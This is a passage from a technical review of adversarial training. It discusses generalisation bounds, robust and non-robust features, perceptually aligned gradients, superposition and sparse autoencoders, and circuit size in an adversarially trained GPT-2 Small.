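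Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on four data sets with perturbation budgets from zero to 8/255. The robust generalisation gap grew with the budget and was already large at 2/255. They also poisoned the training and test images with slight alterations, which are designed to sabotage adversarial training and add patterns that are easy to learn. On CIFAR-100, stronger poisoning narrowed the gap on the poisoned data but also lowered robust test accuracy. A bound that is the same for every distribution cannot reflect this effect.

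He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, derive stability from differential privacy, which requires that replacing one training example barely changes the probability of ending up with any given set of weights. Their argument relies on the size of the gradients and does not need kinks. The larger the ratio of the largest gradient norm in adversarial training to the largest in natural training, the weaker the privacy guarantee and the larger the bound on the gap. The bound is of order √(log n)/n, and they report that experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 agree with it. In this account the attack directly raises the influence of each example, which would correspond to a larger L in the bound for natural training. Liu and colleagues' finding that larger budgets leave larger gradients late in training is consistent with this.

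### The attack as a source of instability

Most of these bounds treat the attack as an exact maximisation, whereas practical adversarial training uses PGD. *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2025) bases its bounds on how strongly the attack itself amplifies small differences, and attributes robust overfitting to the sign function in PGD. Suppose two runs have gradients of 0.0001 and −0.0001 at the same colour value. The sign function maps these to +1 and −1, so with a budget of eight levels the two perturbed values can end up 16 levels apart. The paper also finds poor behaviour in a wide family of similar attacks, so replacing the sign alone would probably not be enough. Consistent with this, Rice and colleagues found that networks also overfitted under $\ell_2$ training, where PGD normally divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its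 sign.

Xiao and colleagues' bound also grows when the attack fails to find the perturbation that maximises the loss, but by no more than a factor of three, because two perturbations within the budget are at most 2ε apart. In simulations, Xing and colleagues found larger generalisation gaps when the attacks were inaccurate.

*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) extends the convex bound to a network of computers that each hold part of the data and average their weights with their neighbours. The formula is the same as Xiao and colleagues', with n now the total number of examples. In a logistic regression experiment on ten computers, each with ten examples of 200 features, the robust generalisation gap grew with the budget and training time, and was smaller when every computer could communicate with every other.

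The gap's growth with ε agrees with the bound but does not test its mechanism. Under the $\ell_2$ attack in the experiment, the robust logistic loss has a kink only where all the weights are zero, so at most steps the gradient has no jump that could separate two runs. The gap may have grown for another reason, possibly because 100 examples are too few to determine 200 weights and some of the labels were deliberately wrong.

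### Constants and features

All the upper bounds depend on constants that hold for every set of weights the algorithm could reach. L, A and B are easy to define for a linear model with bounded inputs. For a deep network they may have no finite value unless the weights are also bounded, and a value that covers all possible weights could be far larger than the values that occur during training. The experiments compare the direction of an effect, such as a gap that grows with the budget, and do not insert measured constants into the formula. A better proof with the same constants reduced the convex bound in the table from 49.1 to 0.28, so the size of an upper bound is weak evidence about the size of the gap.

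The lower bounds do not settle the matter either, because they concern specially built losses. A more direct test would train pairs of deep networks on data sets that differ in one image, with the same initial weights and random choices, and measure how quickly the networks in each pair diverge under natural and adversarial training. For the theory to hold, adversarially trained pairs must differ more than naturally trained pairs in their loss on new images, not only in their weights, since two distant sets of weights can represent nearly the same function.

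Stability also does not restrict what a network learns. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that the definition favours no particular form of hypothesis. An algorithm that ignores its training data and always returns the same classifier is perfectly stable and has an expected generalisation gap of zero. Of two equally stable algorithms, one could rely on an object's shape and the other on the texture of its background, and both would have the same bound.

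## Learned features and what geometric measures say about them

Like stability, geometric measures do not determine which evidence a classifier uses. For example, if two pixels in every image each carry the label, a linear classifier that reads only the first can have the same margins and Lipschitz constant as one that reads only the second, and both have zero curvature. Researchers have therefore also studied features, the patterns in an image that a network responds to.

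### Robust and non-robust features

With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f(x) is useful if its average agreement with the label, ρ, is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker changes every image within the budget:

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,],\qquad \rho_\epsilon=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \rho-\epsilon L$$

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of f, and the two sides are equal for a linear feature. Suppose every colour value in a CIFAR image has mean +0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2. The average of all 3,072 values then predicts the label correctly 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can shift this average by 0.031, about three times its signal of 0.01, and make the prediction wrong almost every time. A single colour value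 with a signal of 0.5 also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the same attack removes only 6% of its signal.

The Lipschitz constant therefore limits how much of a feature an attacker can remove, but whether the rest is still useful depends on how strong the signal is in the data, as in the two-point example.

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues argued that photographs contain many non-robust features and that networks use them because these features predict the label. In one experiment, they used an attack to alter each training image towards a wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. A network trained on these apparently mislabelled images learned to classify ordinary ones correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) include this result among the facts that a theory of adversarial examples has to explain.

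The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class in real images. If an attack only exploited an accidental steep spot in one network's loss, another network would learn nothing about real images from its perturbations. Curvature and Lipschitz constants give no reason to expect such patterns.

### Input gradients that resemble the object

In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues reported that the input gradients of robust networks match human perception much better than those of naturally trained ones. Others then found the same in networks defended by randomized smoothing, so training on adversarial examples is not necessary for this match.

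Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the resemblance in their ImageNet networks by correlating the size of the loss gradient at each pixel with the strength of the image's edges there, both on logarithmic scales. Over 10,000 validation images, the average correlation was −0.44 after natural training and +0.57 after adversarial training. It was also +0.57 in the network trained with a gradient-norm penalty and no perturbed images, so smoothness at the original images was enough to produce the resemblance.

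The gradients of the two robust networks still differ in some ways. The adversarially trained network's gradients contain more values very close to zero, almost all in the green colour channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues could not explain this, and doubling the penalty on the green channel slightly lowered robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network also has large gradients on most of the images it misclassifies, whereas the other network often has small ones there.

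It is not obvious why making a gradient shorter should also make it look like the image. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on the image manifold, the surface near which natural images lie. They split the gradient at an image into a part along this surface and a part perpendicular to it, and call a network off-manifold robust if perpendicular noise changes its output relatively little. For very small Gaussian noise u, the output changes by about u·∇f, so

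$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\ \approx\ \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

where "off" marks the perpendicular part. Their theorem says that a network is off-manifold robust exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold, and the formula shows that these are two descriptions of one ratio. The substantial claim is that robust training makes the ratio small.

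Suppose a linear model is trained on data that lie in a subspace, with a penalty on the length of its weights. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace has no effect on any prediction, so only the penalty acts on it, and it shrinks to zero. The penalty also shrinks the part along the subspace, but the classification loss counteracts this because that part separates the classes. Training against an $\ell_2$ attacker has the same effect, since the worst-case loss contains the length of the weights.

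Nobody has proved this for deep networks, so Srinivas and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with a gradient-norm penalty, randomized smoothing or $\ell_2$ adversarial training. They used an autoencoder to estimate the manifold. As they strengthened each method, the network's response to perpendicular noise fell, while its response to noise along the manifold stayed about the same. At still higher strengths, both the response along the manifold and accuracy fell.

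They also compared each network's gradient with the direction that makes the picture more probable under a diffusion model (an image generator). With every method they used, the similarity rose with the strength of the robust training, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. A small Lipschitz constant is therefore not enough to produce image-like gradients, because the gradients become less image-like when the network is too flat.

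The autoencoder and the diffusion model are both approximations, but Srinivas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew which pixels mattered. They added an irrelevant letter "A" to images of handwritten digits. The naturally trained network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger. Image-like gradients seem to follow from smoothness and accuracy together, so they are weak evidence that a robust network has learned features that an equally smooth and accurate network would not.

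### Features that share dimensions

The theory of superposition concerns how a network stores its features. It assumes that a layer's activations h are a sum $\sum_j a_j v_j$, where $a_j$ is the strength of feature j in the current input and $v_j$ is the direction that represents it. A layer with n units has room for only n perpendicular directions. If the network stores more features than that, some directions overlap, and reading off feature j (with directions of length 1) gives

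$$v_j^\top h = a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i^\top v_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so the interference is small, and a ReLU unit with a negative bias can remove it. But an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that their contributions add up.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies a network that compresses a list of features x into a narrow layer and reconstructs it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$, where the columns of W are the feature directions. The measure of superposition is the number of features per dimension, $\|W\|_F^2/n$, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of units. The network became easier to attack as the features became sparser (more often zero), and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues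 hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

In this model, more superposition (more features per dimension) makes the network steeper, which raises its Lipschitz constant. When its ReLU is active, reconstructed feature j changes with the input at a rate of up to $\|W^\top v_j\|$. If the network stores m features with unit-length directions in n dimensions, the average square of this rate is at least m/n, the number of features per dimension. With 100 features in 20 dimensions it is at least 5, compared with 1 for perpendicular features, so an $\ell_2$ attacker can typically move an output at least 2.2 times as far.

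The same idea applies to a classifier's last layer, which has one direction $w_c$ for each class c. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a linear network that passes its input through a narrow layer with weights $W_e$ and then chooses the class with the highest score. The best $\ell_2$ attack from class j to class k is

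$$\delta\ \propto\ W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)$$

where $w_k-w_j$ is perpendicular to the decision boundary between the two classes. Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula, in networks with three times as many classes as dimensions. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attacks all failed.

The experiment's design makes that result less surprising. In this data set, every input coordinate is evidence for exactly one class, and the researchers recomputed the true label after each attack. The data therefore contain no non-robust features of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described, so only the network's compression can create a vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

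They also trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer before the last one, and used the class directions to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged 0.89 with a layer of two units and 0.16 with ten. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has room for ten perpendicular class directions but still has no robust accuracy after natural training, so overlap between class directions is probably not the main cause of its vulnerability. Features may still overlap in earlier layers. Strong weight decay can also restore the correlation without a narrow layer. When it reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

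Overlap also helps explain why perturbations made on one network often fool another. In Stevinson and colleagues' linear networks, correlations between the input features determined how the network arranged its directions. With strong correlations, networks trained from different random starts had nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred between them, compared with only 5% when the features were uncorrelated.

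### Whether adversarial training reduces superposition

If overlapping features cause vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce the overlap. Gorton and Lewis found this reduction in the reconstruction model with 100 features and 20 units. At the same sparsity, adversarially trained models stored fewer features per dimension, and the average overlap between two features was about half that in naturally trained models. But the amount of superposition does not determine robustness, since adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, and vulnerability dropped temporarily where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

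Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that takes a layer's activations x and computes a longer list $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b)$. It then rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions, each weighted by one entry of z. These directions are the estimated features. Training keeps most entries of z at zero, so each input uses only a few of them.

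Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with $\ell_2$ budgets from 0 to 5. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they have no hypothesis for another cause. Another possible cause is that robust networks ignore fine detail, which makes their activations simpler and easier to reconstruct whether or not their features overlap.

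They also found that adversarial images activate more features. In the last stage of the network, PGD images activated 351 entries on average, compared with 126 for the original images. This fits the idea that attacks work by turning on many features at once.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They measured the share $p_i$ of an autoencoder's total activation that goes to entry i and calculated the effective number of features:

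$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Four entries with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced F by up to 50% in the early layers but increased it up to fourfold in the deep ones. The increase disappeared when the network was a quarter of its usual width. In small networks on MNIST, adversarial training reduced F when the layer had 8 units and increased it when the layer had 512. With more classes, the effect shifted towards a reduction.

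Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features to become robust, while one without it drops some. This might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, since the thousand classes of ImageNet leave a ResNet-18 much less spare capacity than the ten of CIFAR-10. The two studies also used different measures, reconstruction error and the number of entries in use. Bereska and colleagues warn that their counts depend on the autoencoder's settings, so only counts made with identical settings can be usefully compared.

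### Seventy dropped features

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) investigated which features disappear, using the same reconstruction model with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The main experiment multiplied the values of 30 randomly chosen "robust" features by 6.0 and those of the other 70 "non-robust" features by 0.2. Each feature was zero in 78% to 90% of examples. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels, the naturally trained model dropped none.

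This result follows largely from the choice of amplitudes. When features are zero 90% of the time, an active non-robust feature has an average value of 0.19 and an active robust one 5.7. The attacker's budget is a tenth of the average length of an input, or about 0.9, which is nearly five times the size of a non-robust feature. The attacker can therefore erase a non-robust feature or create a false one, but can change a robust feature by only about a sixth. Losing a robust feature also adds 900 times as much squared error as losing a non-robust one.

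The rule from the linear case, to ignore whatever the attacker can cancel, predicts the same outcome without superposition. The experiment does show that the attacker causes the drop, since the naturally trained model stored the weak features at high sparsity. A harder test would give the features a continuous range of amplitudes and check whether they disappear at the amplitude predicted from the attack budget.

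Elimadi adds that the dropped features overlapped more harmfully with the rest than the kept ones did. It is unclear what these figures describe, because the published formula uses $WW^\top$, a 20-by-20 matrix, which gives one number for each hidden unit instead of one for each feature. Adversarial training still dropped more features than natural training at these sparsity levels when all 100 features had the same amplitude, so that result does not depend on the chosen amplitudes. However, Elimadi had excluded very low and very high sparsity, where the two kinds of training behave alike.

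### Features and circuits in GPT-2 Small

In a later experiment, Elimadi (2026, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*) continued training copies of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on the same billion tokens of text. One copy trained naturally. For the others, part of the training loss was computed on text after a ten-step attack had perturbed its token embeddings (the vectors that represent the words). An attack raised the loss of the most robust copy by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the naturally trained copy.

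The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Paul arrived, Paul handed the keys to", where the right answer is "Anna". Every copy got at least 99.4% of these right, so differences in skill cannot explain differences in how the copies do the task.

Elimadi fitted a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 entries to the activations entering the eighth block of each copy. On the task's key words, 1,612 features were active in the naturally trained copy and 1,196, or 26% fewer, in the adversarially trained one. The autoencoder's error was also 2.65% lower for the adversarially trained copy. That copy's activations also appeared simpler on a measure that needs no autoencoder, based on how quickly the variance of the activations falls off across directions.

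Fewer features need not mean a simpler computation. A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces a particular behaviour when the rest of the network receives misleading input. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections (edges) between its attention heads and other components. Elimadi ranked them by their estimated effect on the task and kept the top k. Every other edge carried the values it would have had if the two names in the sentence were swapped. The circuit's faithfulness is

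$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit})-Y(\text{swapped})}{Y(\text{intact})-Y(\text{swapped})}$$

where Y is the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. If the intact model scores 3, the fully swapped one −3 and the circuit 2.4, the faithfulness is 90%.

| Faithfulness | Edges needed, natural training | Edges needed, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
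| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The adversarially trained copy had the smaller circuit only at 90% and 95% faithfulness. To reach 95%, the naturally trained copy needed about half of its edges. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so each figure is an upper limit on the size needed, and the ties at 80% and 85% could hide moderate differences. The advantage at high faithfulness appeared in all four robust copies that passed the checks for task skill and gradient masking, and again with a different set of training texts.

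Adversarial training might also shrink the circuit without simplifying the computation. Feeding wrong values into the unused edges is a perturbation, and a model trained to withstand perturbations may tolerate it better. But that tolerance should help at every circuit size, and averaged over all sizes the naturally trained copy's circuits were more faithful. The evidence comes from one small model, one kind of attack and one task on which the copies performed equally well. On a second task, comparing years, adversarial training weakened the behaviour, so Elimadi does not consider the smaller circuit there a fair comparison.

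### Separating features from smoothness

Feature accounts make predictions that one network's curvature or Lipschitz constant cannot, such as whether an attack will transfer to another network or which other class scores it will change. One possible objection is that the causal evidence for these accounts comes mostly from toy models, whose designers choose the features, and that the accounts restate smoothness in other words. The second point is largely true in the toy models, where a linear feature is robust when its signal exceeds the perturbation budget times its Lipschitz constant, and storing more features per dimension raises the Lipschitz constant of the outputs.

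Gorton and Lewis say the missing experiment is to directly change the amount of superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changes. To isolate the effect of superposition, the experiment would also have to hold smoothness fixed, because reducing the overlap between features would probably make the network smoother too.

Stevinson and colleagues' method makes this possible because the width of the layer they insert controls how much the class directions overlap. A researcher could train image classifiers with layers of different widths and adjust a gradient penalty until all the networks had the same natural accuracy, score leads, local Lipschitz constant and linearity error over the budget. If robust accuracy still fell as the layer narrowed, overlap would affect robustness independently of these properties. If it stayed the same, superposition would affect robustness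 only by making networks steeper. Their ResNet-50s would suit this experiment better than their transformers, because the transformers' natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 89.3% with ten units to 58.7% with two.

An easier comparison could use the two robust Swin networks of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, which have similar gradients at the original images, although the adversarially trained one is 4.5 points more robust. Fitting identical sparse autoencoders to both and measuring how many cross-class features each network uses would test whether training on adversarial examples produces features that smoothness around natural images does not.
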